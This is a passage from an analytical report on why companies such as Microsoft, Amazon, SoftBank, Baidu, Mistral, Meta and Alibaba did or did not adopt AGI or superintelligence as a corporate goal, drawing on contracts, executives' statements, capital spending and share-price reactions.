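The 2023 test measured earning power instead of intelligence. A system could pass by doing one very lucrative job, without matching people at anything else. OpenAI's board only had to find, using a method Microsoft had approved, that the system could earn the money, not that it already had.

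Under these terms, a declaration of AGI would have cost Microsoft a great deal. Fortune (2025) reported that the company worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely based on a high-performing model. According to The Decoder, Nadella dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. He may have believed that, but he also had a strong financial reason to set the threshold high.

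### The new deal and the new team

Microsoft (2025) announced revised terms with OpenAI on 28 October 2025 and stated that it could now pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would still have to stay below a computing power threshold. That threshold was well above the computing power of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

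Nine days later, on 6 November, Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team. He would lead it, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. Simonyan had worked at DeepMind and then helped Suleyman found the start-up Inflection. Goldman and Kahn report that the team also included researchers hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In his founding essay, Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. The three main uses he gives are a personal companion for everyone, medical diagnosis, and cheap clean energy. Microsoft had some results in diagnosis, where its MAI-DxO system solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors.

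He rules out several kinds of AI that other developers might build:

- a system without limits that acts with a high degree of autonomy
- a system designed to beat all humans at all tasks
- superintelligence pursued as a technical challenge, with no particular human problem to solve
- any system that people cannot keep subordinate and under control

He says nobody has given him a reassuring answer to how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. They would have to keep doing so as the system changed. He expects specialised systems to pose a milder version of this problem. That is plausible for a diagnostic tool, but a companion that helps people learn, plan and get things done would need much more general abilities.

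The essay is harder to reconcile with Suleyman's plans for self-improving AI. On the day it appeared, he told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, and that Microsoft was "also pursuing" it. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) reports that a year later he called AI improving AI a dangerous capability. He could believe without contradiction that it is both dangerous and necessary, as Zuckerberg does. But a system that keeps redesigning itself is difficult to keep within the limits he describes.

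### Whether the contract had held Microsoft back

The nine-day gap is strong evidence that the contract determined when Microsoft could announce the team. It doesn't show that Microsoft had wanted superintelligence all along, and the contract could have kept Microsoft from pursuing that goal only if somebody at the company already had it.

In a March 2026 email to staff, quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses*, Suleyman wrote that he had come to Microsoft "to create Superintelligence". Kahn describes the job Suleyman took in 2024 more modestly, writing that Nadella wanted someone to build models in case of trouble at OpenAI, whose board had just fired and reinstated Altman, and to win more users for Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

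Nadella's desire for independence from OpenAI is much better documented than any desire to build AGI. In April 2022, while planning a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development to OpenAI. He added that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. So even without the ban, Microsoft might not have been able to make a serious attempt at AGI before 2023.

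Microsoft also accepted these restrictions and put more money into OpenAI while they were in force. Nadella may have thought that he was buying a share in AGI and didn't need Microsoft to build its own, or that the right to build AGI was worth little because nobody was likely to succeed soon. Either way, his managers had much less reason than Zuckerberg to make AGI the company's own purpose.

The end of the ban allowed Microsoft to begin training larger models, but it does not explain why the company called the result superintelligence. Another manager with the same freedom could have promised only that Microsoft would have its own frontier models. Meta had put "superintelligence" in its laboratory's name four months earlier, and Goldman and Kahn described Microsoft as the latest company to adopt the label, which they considered better marketing than science. Suleyman told Kahn that the name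 reflected the team's ambitions and would help it recruit top researchers.

### Suleyman's history with AI risk

Suleyman heard the arguments about AI risk at DeepMind, if not earlier, at least from Legg. He was more interested in the harm AI might do soon. In June 2015 he said that existential risk had become a distraction from the real questions of ethics and safety, and that AI would be a tool whose capabilities people would limit.

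Suleyman later became more worried. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave* argues that societies must contain AI and synthetic biology, and that doing so may be close to impossible. It focuses more on misuse and the rapid spread of powerful tools than on a single machine taking over, and it calls the debate over when superintelligence will arrive a red herring. In 2025 he included "superintelligence" in his team's name.

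Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, considers his concern genuine because he held it long before ChatGPT. Albergotti also notes that the concern suits Microsoft's business, because the company's customers would be happy with average intelligence that was extremely reliable, and a system people can control is easier to sell to a bank or a hospital.

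Suleyman shares the safety community's fear of losing control of AI, but he still disagrees with many of its members, including about what could cause that loss. In September 2026, *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reported that he dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame". Two days later, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that Anthropic's way of training its model could make AI impossible to control.

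Microsoft therefore meets conditions that Meta and the Chinese firms do not. Its AI chief encountered the arguments about AI risk more than a decade before the company adopted the goal, and he discussed them in the announcement. His questions about aligning a system smarter than its makers are specific to the safety community, while the word "superintelligence" is also used outside it. If he had started the team as his own company, it would be outside the scope of this report for the same reason as xAI.

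Microsoft had contact with the AI-risk community, so its case can't show whether a firm would declare superintelligence a goal without such contact. Nadella and Scott wanted to catch up with Google in 2019, and Nadella feared dependence on OpenAI in 2022, both before Microsoft hired Suleyman. Those motives were probably enough for Microsoft to build its own large models eventually, but Suleyman's arrival better explains why the company described them as a safer kind of superintelligence.

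### The team under new management

Nadella reorganised Microsoft's AI work in March 2026. He took the consumer version of Copilot away from Suleyman but left him responsible for models. Microsoft says Suleyman took an active part in the change. In a memo quoted by The Decoder, Nadella promised to strengthen the company's commitment to its "superintelligence mission". Its aims included better test scores, lower costs, meeting business customers' needs and research breakthroughs, which most software companies would want from any model.

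At the end of that month about 500 members of the team met in Miami to plan much larger training runs. Suleyman told Kahn that Microsoft would need two to three years to catch up with the leading laboratories. He wanted the company to be self-sufficient before 2030, since its access to OpenAI's technology ends in 2032. In April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

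Ali Farhadi joined in the spring with several colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the University of Washington. By August he headed the Superintelligence team, while Suleyman remained chief executive of Microsoft AI. Foley describes Farhadi's priorities as high-quality general and specialised models, including one for healthcare built with the Mayo Clinic. He expects companies to compete on cost and reliability more than on size. When she asked him about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means."

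Farhadi may only have meant that people define the term too loosely, which is true. But he runs the team that Suleyman created, under the same name and at the same employer, so his answer allows a rare comparison between the two managers. The aim of self-sufficiency persisted much more under Farhadi than the talk of surpassing human intelligence did. This suggests that self-sufficiency was Microsoft's aim and that surpassing human intelligence was largely Suleyman's.

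### Amazon's AGI organisation

Amazon used the word "AGI" two years before Microsoft announced its team. In June 2022, before ChatGPT, Rohit Prasad, then head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa, said that Alexa was moving towards "generalizable intelligence". He meant a system that could handle several tasks, adapt to its surroundings and learn new concepts with little help, not an all-knowing machine that could do anything. A year later he was head scientist for artificial general intelligence, with the job of building large language models.

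ChatGPT had made Alexa look old-fashioned since Prasad gave his earlier definition, and Amazon probably wanted his new title to show customers and researchers that it was competing. The title may also have reflected some interest he already had, though his earlier definition was deliberately modest. His organisation later produced the Nova models, which Amazon announced in December 2024 and sells through its cloud service.

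Amazon's goal became more explicit after Luan arrived. He had worked at OpenAI while it developed its early GPT models, and in 2022 he co-founded Adept, a start-up that said it was building general intelligence. Amazon hired him and much of Adept's staff in June 2024. In December it opened the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, led by Luan, to develop agents that can act in the digital and physical worlds. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, joined the effort after Amazon made a similar deal with his company, Covariant.

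Luan defined AGI as a system that could help people do anything they do on a computer. Taken literally, this definition covers most intellectual work and is close to the usual meaning of AGI. In March 2025, Amazon released the lab's first product, Nova Act, for testing. It performed short tasks in a web browser, such as filling in forms and choosing dates from a calendar. Luan argued that agents had to do such simple tasks dependably before they could do longer ones, so starting with them was consistent with pursuing AGI.

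Luan cannot have given Amazon the goal, because Prasad had held the AGI title for about a year before Luan came. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, announced in September 2023, also came slightly after the title. At Microsoft the order was the reverse, and the DeepMind co-founder arrived first. Exposure through staff may have made some people at Amazon take AGI more seriously, but it does not explain why the company chose the name.

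Amazon's early connection to OpenAI also does little to explain why it took up AGI as a goal. Its cloud business was among OpenAI's first donors in 2015, and GeekWire reports that by 2016 it was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million. Amazon was giving a discount to an attractive customer, and it did not start an AGI organisation for another seven years.

In December 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy announced that Prasad would leave. Jassy put Peter DeSantis, a long-serving manager of Amazon's cloud infrastructure, in charge of a new group that combined the AGI organisation with Amazon's chip design and quantum computing teams. Abbeel took over research on the most advanced models. Luan left early in 2026, less than two years after joining.

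Luan seems to have treated AGI as a real goal, with a definition and a research plan, while the rest of Amazon seems to use the term more as the name of the department that makes its models. Unlike Zuckerberg and Wu, Jassy is not known to have explained why his company should build AGI, and he chose an expert in data centres to succeed Prasad.

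## Firms with another route to the goal, and rivals that declined it

All the firms examined so far took up AGI or superintelligence as a goal, at least in name. Studying only these firms cannot show why they adopted it. They had all seen ChatGPT succeed, for example, but so had thousands of companies that never mentioned AGI. Comparing them with people who arrived at the goal without AI-risk founders, and with OpenAI's competitors that declined it, can help.

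Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, Larry Page of Google and the programmer John Carmack aimed at very advanced AI before ChatGPT was released. Baidu, Mistral and Apple faced the same rival as Meta and Alibaba but did not declare AGI their purpose.

### Masayoshi Son's thirty-year forecast

Son founded SoftBank, a Japanese technology and investment company. In June 2010, while presenting a 30-year plan to shareholders, he forecast that computers would overtake the human brain. DeepMind started later that year, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

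In February 2017 Son repeated the forecast at a trade fair in Barcelona. Total Telecom reports that he expected a processor to have more transistors by 2018 than the brain has neurons, which he put at 30 billion. Within 30 years, he said, computers would have an IQ of 10,000, against 100 for the average person. The comparison between transistors and neurons is crude, since a transistor does far less than a neuron and a more common estimate for the brain is 86 billion neurons. But anyone who followed the chip industry could have made it without reading about AI risk.

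Son also relied on research results. In slides from October 2016, SoftBank Group (2016) compared AI's score of 96.4% in recognising images with 94.9% for people, and listed AlphaGo's victory over a human champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a laboratory with an AI-risk founder, but Son used this example six years after he had made his forecast.

Some of his vocabulary overlaps with the safety community's. Inverse quotes him asking his Barcelona audience what to call such a machine and answering "Superintelligence", then warning that it would be a risk if people misused it. He may have taken the word from Bostrom, though he is not reported to have named him. In December 2016 he had set up a foundation to support young people in "the coming age of Singularity", according to the Tokyo Forum. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2017, he defined the singularity as the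 point at which computers surpass human brains (Liao 2017, *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years*). The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity, had made the idea popular.

Before ChatGPT, Son acted on his belief mostly by buying companies and investing. Fortune (2017) reported that he gave this belief as his reason for spending $32 billion on the British chip designer ARM. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying that he was in a hurry "to aggregate the cash, to invest", which he did through the $100 billion SoftBank Vision Fund. Both moves also had ordinary commercial purposes. ARM's designs were in most of the world's smartphones, and the fund put much of its money into companies such as Uber and WeWork, which had little to do with superintelligence.

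By June 2024 Son was claiming that his purpose in life was to create a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human (Daniel 2024, *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). He now expected it in about ten years, in the mid-2030s rather than the late 2040s as he had predicted before. In January 2025 SoftBank joined OpenAI in Stargate, a plan to build enormous data centres, and it later became one of OpenAI's largest investors. Son's belief was older than OpenAI, but he pursued it on this scale only once he could invest in OpenAI.

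### Larry Page's ultimate search engine

Page co-founded Google in 1998. His father was a professor of computer science and AI, so Page probably learned about the subject at home. Search Engine Land's *On Google’s 21st birthday, a look back in time* reprints an article, apparently from 1999, in which Page said the best possible search "requires artificial intelligence" because the search engine has to understand the question.

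He went further in an interview that Fortune (2025) dates to October 2000. Asked what he saw himself doing in ten or twenty years, he said AI would be "the ultimate version of Google", according to the transcript in Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. It would understand everything on the web, know exactly what the user wanted and answer any question. He said Google was nowhere near this but could get closer step by step, and that doing so was basically what the company worked on.

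A machine that can answer any question would be close to AGI, although Page described a service that informs people rather than one that does their work. He said this ten years before DeepMind started and in the same year that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, so he is unlikely to have got the idea from the safety community. Page may also have influenced OpenAI's creation. Musk has often said he helped found it because Page, then a friend, did not take the dangers of AI seriously.

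But Page's ambition alone did not make Google an AGI company. For years, Google's steps toward that goal were improvements to search and advertising. It started Google Brain in 2011 but had no laboratory with AGI as its stated purpose until it bought DeepMind in 2014. Page may have wanted DeepMind because he had hoped for AGI since 2000. If so, he came to the ambition on his own but pursued it through a laboratory that had a founder from the AI-risk community.

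### John Carmack and OpenAI's job offer

Carmack wrote much of the code for the video game *Doom* and later joined Facebook when it bought the virtual-reality company Oculus. His start-up, Keen Technologies, exists to build AGI. It raised $20 million in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) lists Nat Friedman, who later joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory, among the lead investors.

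Carmack described how he came to work on AI in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, soon after leaving Meta in December 2022. He had read some of the classic books on AI as a teenager but did not follow the field while he was busy with games, rockets and virtual reality. A decade of results in machine learning persuaded him to look at it seriously. Around 2018 or 2019, he spent a week alone with a computer and reference material, rebuilding the basic methods himself.

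Sam Altman invited John Carmack to a conference, where Carmack found that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, had come to recruit him. He was flattered, since he did not consider himself an expert, and he says the offer "planted the seed" of thinking about what role he could play. When he asked Sutskever what to read, Sutskever gave him a list of about 40 papers that he said covered 90% of what mattered, and Carmack worked through them all.

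He explains in Kushner's *Masters of Disruption* that he turned OpenAI down because it had its own plan and he did not want to be the newcomer trying to change it. He thought researchers at the large laboratories had such similar backgrounds that someone ought to search elsewhere. He also believed one person could write the code for AGI, which he expected to need only a few tens of thousands of lines. By 2025 he was training a robot to play a real Atari console with a camera and a joystick, as Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes.

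He wanted AGI largely for economic reasons. He imagined companies hiring "universal remote employees" from the cloud by the dozen, and thought even a couple of percent chance of success was worth taking for a prize of trillions of dollars. He expected artificial beings to speed up human progress and did not mention catastrophe as a reason for building them.

Carmack's route to AGI therefore did not depend on ChatGPT, but OpenAI's founders influenced it. They gave him encouragement and a reading list of research, and by his own account they helped turn his technical interest into a vocation. Without them he might still have started Keen, because he already knew the basic methods and was unhappy with how Meta spent its money, but probably later.

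### Baidu's refusal

Baidu, China's largest search company, quickly copied OpenAI's ChatGPT and demonstrated its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, has refused ever since to adopt OpenAI's goal of building AGI.

*Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'* (Confino, 2023) takes its title from a remark he made in November 2023, a month after Baidu released its own latest model. He was complaining that too many companies were training their own models when they should have been developing applications. In May 2024 NBC Bay Area reported his view that AGI was more than ten years away.

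Li later expressed doubts about the idea itself. When Campbell (2026), in *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, asked whether he was setting AGI aside, Li said he did not think about it much and trained models to solve Baidu's own application problems. He was not convinced that one model could ever be better than all others at everything. Even someone as clever as Einstein, he argued, cannot solve a problem without knowing it exists. So Baidu had trained Ernie 5.0 to be good at whatever its products needed, such as writing sales scripts for the computer-generated presenters who sell goods in live video.

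The Einstein argument gives companies a good reason to study customers, but it does little to undermine AGI as a goal, since a sufficiently general system could study them too. Li also had a reason to play down a race he did not expect to win. He admitted that Baidu probably could not match Google's and OpenAI's spending on training models.

His position was much the same in November 2026. At an event that month, he called the next stage of AI the "intelligent organisation", a company redesigned around AI agents, according to Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”* (2026). He compared today's companies to factories that had replaced their old engine with an electric motor without changing the building. Baidu previewed another large model at the same event. Five days later, Li warned that heavy spending on AI could become a bubble if it did not bring businesses higher profits, according to AsiaOne's *Baidu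 CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026).

### Mistral's race without the name

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is a harder test for both main explanations because the supposed causes were unusually strong there. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind, which had founders from the AI-risk community, and his co-founders came from Meta. Mensch understood the research as well as almost anyone, and at DeepMind he had co-written an influential paper on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. He started Mistral in response to OpenAI's success, and says in Gil's *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* that he and his co-founders had been waiting for their hour, which "came with GPT".

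But he rejected the goal. In April 2024, Fortune quoted him as saying that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". He added that, as a strong atheist, he believed in neither God nor AGI.

Mensch had softened a little on AGI by January 2026. In a podcast remark reproduced in Global Advisors' *Quote*, he called it largely "a north star" for making systems better over time, though he still thought no single abstraction could solve a company's problems. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) reports that he told students at about the same time that Mistral's job was to turn megawatts into intelligence.

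Mistral has joined the race in most other respects. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 and released its Large 4 model in October. According to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026), Mensch said the model could work for hours on end and that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American leaders. The company planned to increase its computing power sixfold within a year. Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026) that Mistral had no plans to slow down and that Mensch dismissed the American safety debate as an excuse for his rivals' carelessness.

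Mensch justifies all this by Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay of 15 October, in which he argues that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. By his figures, Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Rivalry with foreign suppliers led him to build the most advanced models he could afford, but he did not call AGI their purpose.

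Mistral still declines the goal in its public statements, but its spending and research make it look more like an adopter than Amazon does, since Amazon has an AGI organisation but has hardly explained why. Someone who defines adoption by conduct could reasonably count Mistral as an adopter.

### Apple's silence

Apple's leaders have said much less about AGI than Li or Mensch. In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of device features that rewrite text and summarise messages, and arranged for its assistant Siri to pass some questions to ChatGPT. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple responded to OpenAI's success partly by becoming a customer of the leading laboratories.

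Apple has made no known public statement that AGI or superintelligence is its goal. This is weaker evidence than an open refusal, because Apple is secretive about its research. Entrepreneur reports that by 2017 Apple had contributed to the Vision Fund, which Son said he was raising because superintelligence was coming. Apple evidently could invest in the fund without adopting Son's goal.

### Testing the two explanations

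| Firm | Leader's aims before ChatGPT | Contact with AI-risk founders or their laboratories | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Son forecast superintelligence | None found before his 2010 forecast; later invested in OpenAI | Wants to create superintelligence |
| Google | Page wanted a search engine with full AI | Bought DeepMind in 2014 | Pursues AGI through DeepMind |
| Keen | Carmack took up AGI in about 2019 | OpenAI's founders tried to hire him | Pursues AGI |
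| Baidu | Li invested in AI from 2012 to improve products | Employed Dario Amodei before he joined OpenAI | Trains models for applications |
| Mistral | Mensch researched language models | Mensch worked at DeepMind | Builds frontier models without making AGI its purpose |
| Apple | No AGI aim found | Hired a former OpenAI researcher, Ian Goodfellow, in 2019 | No AGI aim found |

Baidu and Mistral both responded to ChatGPT with language models of their own, as the theory of imitation predicts, but neither declared AGI its purpose. Rivalry with OpenAI is therefore not sufficient to make a firm adopt the goal. It may still make adoption more likely, as Meta's history suggests.

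The same two firms are evidence against the argument that AI's results persuade anyone who can understand them. Baidu's engineers had seen the benefits of scale by 2014, and Mensch had helped measure them. Mensch seems to have concluded that models would keep improving with more computing power, but he still did not find AGI a useful name for what that would lead to.

The timing of Son's and Page's ambitions shows that AI-risk founders weren't necessary for someone to adopt the goal, but acting on it takes much more. Son began trying to create superintelligence with OpenAI as his partner, Google bought DeepMind, and Carmack founded Keen after OpenAI's founders had tried to hire him. None of these is a clear example of a firm going from the idea to a serious attempt without help from a laboratory with AI-risk founders. They might have found other help if those laboratories had never existed,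 but that again depends on whether something else would have taken OpenAI's place.

The cases fit fairly well with an explanation that combines leaders' earlier ambitions with the success of OpenAI and DeepMind. Son, Page, Carmack and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had some such ambition before ChatGPT, and the two labs' work gave them a method, a partner or a reason to hurry. Among leaders without a clear earlier ambition, the labs' success led some, such as Eddie Wu, to adopt the goal, but not others, such as Li. A leader's prior conviction therefore seems important, but it explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that the leader later adopted the goal. Statements that can be dated to before the adoption, such as Page's, are valuable for that reason.

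### Money, control and regulation

The firms that adopted the goal were not consistently richer than those that declined it. Keen started with $20 million, and by ChinaTalk's figures, investors in early 2025 valued each of the main Chinese start-ups except DeepSeek at $3.3 billion or less. Baidu was worth about $50 billion, Mistral reached €21 billion in 2026, and Apple is worth trillions. A shortage of money can still end an attempt. ChinaTalk notes that 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had backed away from building foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. It probably did so because of the cost.

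Computing power doesn't explain the difference either. Baidu designs its own AI chips and runs a cloud business, while DeepSeek named AGI as its goal despite complaining that it had too few chips.

A founder's control seems to make a firm follow its leader's opinion, whether for or against the goal. Son, Zuckerberg, Liang and Carmack could commit their companies to an unusual goal without persuading anyone above them, and Li and Mensch could refuse it just as freely. Hired managers run Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, and of the three only Microsoft has described the goal at any length.

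The firms' existing businesses explain somewhat more. Baidu earns money from search, cloud services and robotaxis, and Mistral builds custom tools for companies, so each can judge a model by how well it does particular jobs. Talk of superintelligence helps Alibaba sell its cloud services. But Baidu sells cloud capacity too, and Anthropic has kept its ambitions while serving many business customers.

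Regulation is the easiest explanation to set aside for Baidu, because Alibaba operates under the same government. ChinaTalk notes that Baidu had to wait months for a licence before it could offer Ernie Bot to the general public. But its Chinese competitors faced the same licensing system and the same American limits on chip sales, and several of them still named AGI as a goal. Baidu and Alibaba are the closest match among these firms, since both are large Chinese internet companies of about the same age with their own language models and cloud services. The most visible difference between them is what their chief executives believe, or find it useful to say, about AGI.

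### A small sample chosen for its contrasts

This section covers firms whose leaders made memorable statements about AGI or were conspicuously silent about it, so it cannot show how often competition with OpenAI leads a company to adopt the goal. Chinese companies alone had released more than a hundred large models by late 2023, and most of their developers never became known for an opinion on AGI. The selection is also biased towards people like Son, whose forecasts people remember because he became rich enough to act on them, while an executive who made the same forecast in 2010 and then did nothing would be hard to find.

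These numbers are also too small to be stable. Of the eight adopters from DeepSeek to Microsoft whose first statements can be compared, two (Meta and Microsoft), or 25%, had documented contact with AI-risk founders or their former colleagues before declaring the goal. Among the three decliners, the share is 33% if only Mistral counts, 67% if Apple's hiring of Goodfellow also counts, and 100% if Baidu's former employee Amodei is added. Contact looks more common among the decliners on every count, but this is weak evidence that it puts companies off AGI, because one engineer's career can move the figure by 33 percentage points.

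Who belongs in each group can also change. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor, called believers in AGI delusional in 2024, then said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it, according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba declared AGI its goal that same month, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. In January 2025, this comparison would have placed Alibaba with Baidu among the firms that had declined the goal.

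## Whether the firms act on the goal and on its risks

Some analysts think that "superintelligence" is mostly a label for products a company would have built anyway, and that executives use it to raise money, hire researchers and lift the share price. If so, Meta and Alibaba adopted a slogan from OpenAI, not a new goal.

*Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) reports analysts' view that Meta's investors still wanted better products that hold people's attention and sell more advertisements, and that superintelligent models would be only a means to that end. Advertising supplies nearly all of Meta's revenue, which was more than $46 billion in one quarter of 2025. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, liked Meta's prospects because the company depended less on research than on using AI to attract more daily users. *Life After Llama*, an article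 on Meta's Muse Spark model, likewise notes that Meta was investing in the abilities its products needed most, such as understanding images and answering questions about health.

Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester disagreed. He told Goldman that Meta wanted the most powerful models and that superintelligence gave it a "North Star" to rally around. But a company can rally around a goal without expecting to reach it. Arthur Mensch of Mistral used the same image for AGI but refused to make it his company's purpose.

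Jordan Schneider and Afra Wang have suspected Chinese executives of talking about AGI to attract investors, prestige or subsidies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less cynical reading. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, writes that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. On this account, the goal is real but more modest than what many Americans mean by AGI.

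A company can easily say that its goal is AGI or superintelligence, so better evidence comes from decisions that would hurt its business if it did not mean what it said.

### Capital spending

The table shows capital spending according to the companies' own results and forecasts. They count leases differently, so small differences between them mean little.

| Firm | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
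| Amazon | $83 billion | $131 billion | About $200 billion, as planned in February |
| Microsoft (years to June) | $56 billion | $88 billion | $72 billion in the first half |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $130 billion to $145 billion, as forecast |
| Alibaba | $12 billion (year to March 2025) | About $18 billion a year, the average of its three-year plan | About $18 billion, on the same average |

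According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Brookings connects the American data-centre boom with the hope of building AGI. But a firm's spending is a poor guide to its goal, since Amazon spends the most of the four firms in the table and has said the least about why it wants AGI.

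Amazon and Microsoft rent out much of their computing power, and Amazon's spending total also includes warehouses. Both would have built many data centres for their cloud customers whatever they thought about AGI. Those customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, so a cloud company can spend billions on another firm's attempt at AGI without sharing that goal.

Ordinary cloud growth could also justify Alibaba's plans, so a cloud company with no interest in superintelligence might have made similar ones. In his September 2025 speech on superintelligence, Eddie Wu said that Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022 (TechNode, 2025), which is growth of about 26% a year. Three weeks earlier, Hsu and Ding (2025) had reported in *Alibaba gains $50 billion value after AI progress fuels rally* that sales at its cloud business were up 26%. The match is partly luck, and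 computing power would grow faster than energy use because newer chips do more work with the same energy. But Wu also expected only five or six large cloud platforms to survive worldwide, which is a good commercial reason to build early.

Meta is a better test because it has no cloud business of comparable size. Its revenue grew by about 22% in both 2024 and 2025. If capital spending had grown at that rate from the $28.1 billion of 2023, it would reach this level in 2026:

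28.1 × 1.22³ ≈ $51 billion

The midpoint of Meta's spending forecast for 2026 is $137.5 billion. On this rough estimate, advertising growth accounts for a little over a third of that, leaving about $86 billion unexplained. Advertising's true share is probably higher, because the programs that choose posts and advertisements need more computing power than they used to.

Much of the rest is for large AI models. IBM's *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* describes two of Meta's planned clusters, Prometheus and Hyperion, as designed for large-scale model training, and says that one site will cover an area comparable to most of Manhattan. Meta would not build these if it only wanted to use a fashionable word. But it also needs enormous computing power if billions of people are to use its personal agents every day. The spending therefore shows that Zuckerberg is betting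 on advanced AI, but not whether he expects superintelligence or a very good assistant.

### Share prices

Wu's speech of 24 September 2025 seems to be a good example of the word lifting a share price. Alibaba's shares rose to their highest level in nearly four years (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Its US-traded shares gained as much as 10.5% during the day and closed 8.2% higher (Li, 2025, *Alibaba Stock Surges Over 8% on Spending Boost and AI Partnership*).

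Alibaba also said the same day that it would spend more than the 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) it had promised in February, and announced a partnership with the chip designer Nvidia and its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Semafor's *Alibaba shares soar on AI spending boost* (2025) attributed the rise in Alibaba's shares to the spending plan. Asianet Newsable, citing CNBC, reported that Wu said Alibaba would increase its investment "in anticipation of" the era of artificial superintelligence. The share price doesn't show how investors would have reacted to the superintelligence goal or the spending plan alone.

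Alibaba's shares have also made large gains that did not follow a speech about superintelligence. On 13 February 2025 they rose as much as 9.2% on a report that Alibaba was working with Apple, according to Fortune (2025). On 1 September they rose more than 19% after the company reported its AI and cloud revenue. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley attended the September conference and called Alibaba "the best AI enabler in China", The Edge Singapore reported. "Enabler" here refers to supplying AI to other businesses.

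Meta's history is just as hard to interpret. Zuckerberg published his superintelligence letter on the day Meta announced quarterly results. In August 2025, when news came out that Alexandr Wang was reorganising Meta's AI staff to reach superintelligence faster, the shares fell more than 2% before recovering most of the loss. Other technology shares were also weak that day. In April 2026, Meta's shares rose 6% as it released Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Fortune wrote that the model seemed to put Meta back in the AI race, if its published test scores held up.

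On these few days, investors seemed to care more about revenue, spending plans and working models than about the word "superintelligence". This weakens the idea that the word lifted share prices, but it is little evidence of why executives used it, since they may have wrongly expected investors to reward it.

### Research that only a believer would fund

A company that wants only better products should stop funding research that no longer improves them. It would have no reason to fund years of work with no planned product, or to study how people could control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Research into self-improving AI is a weaker sign that a company is pursuing AGI or superintelligence, because any software company would like its AI to do some of its engineers' work.

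DeepSeek comes closest to passing this test. Graylin writes that it has no conventional business model and is developing models that handle images and sound as well as text because it thinks AGI requires them. He also thinks its valuation rests on its fame as a national champion and the expectation of Chinese state support. Investors may therefore be paying for that status even if the founder, Liang Wenfeng, is sincere about AGI. But his own large investment in the 2026 funding round would be odd if AGI were only a slogan for attracting other people's money.

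Lin Junyang's team at Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve customers, which suggests that the company did not give the goal priority. American limits on chip sales may explain part of this, because a company with too few chips will serve its paying customers first. Brookings names Liang and Wu as the exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than about efficiency, wide use and putting AI into physical products.

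The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published strategy from DeepSeek or Alibaba for managing catastrophic risks from AGI and superintelligence. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, told the institute that it had a strategy but had not published it. Meta had no strategy, though it had begun to engage with the subject.

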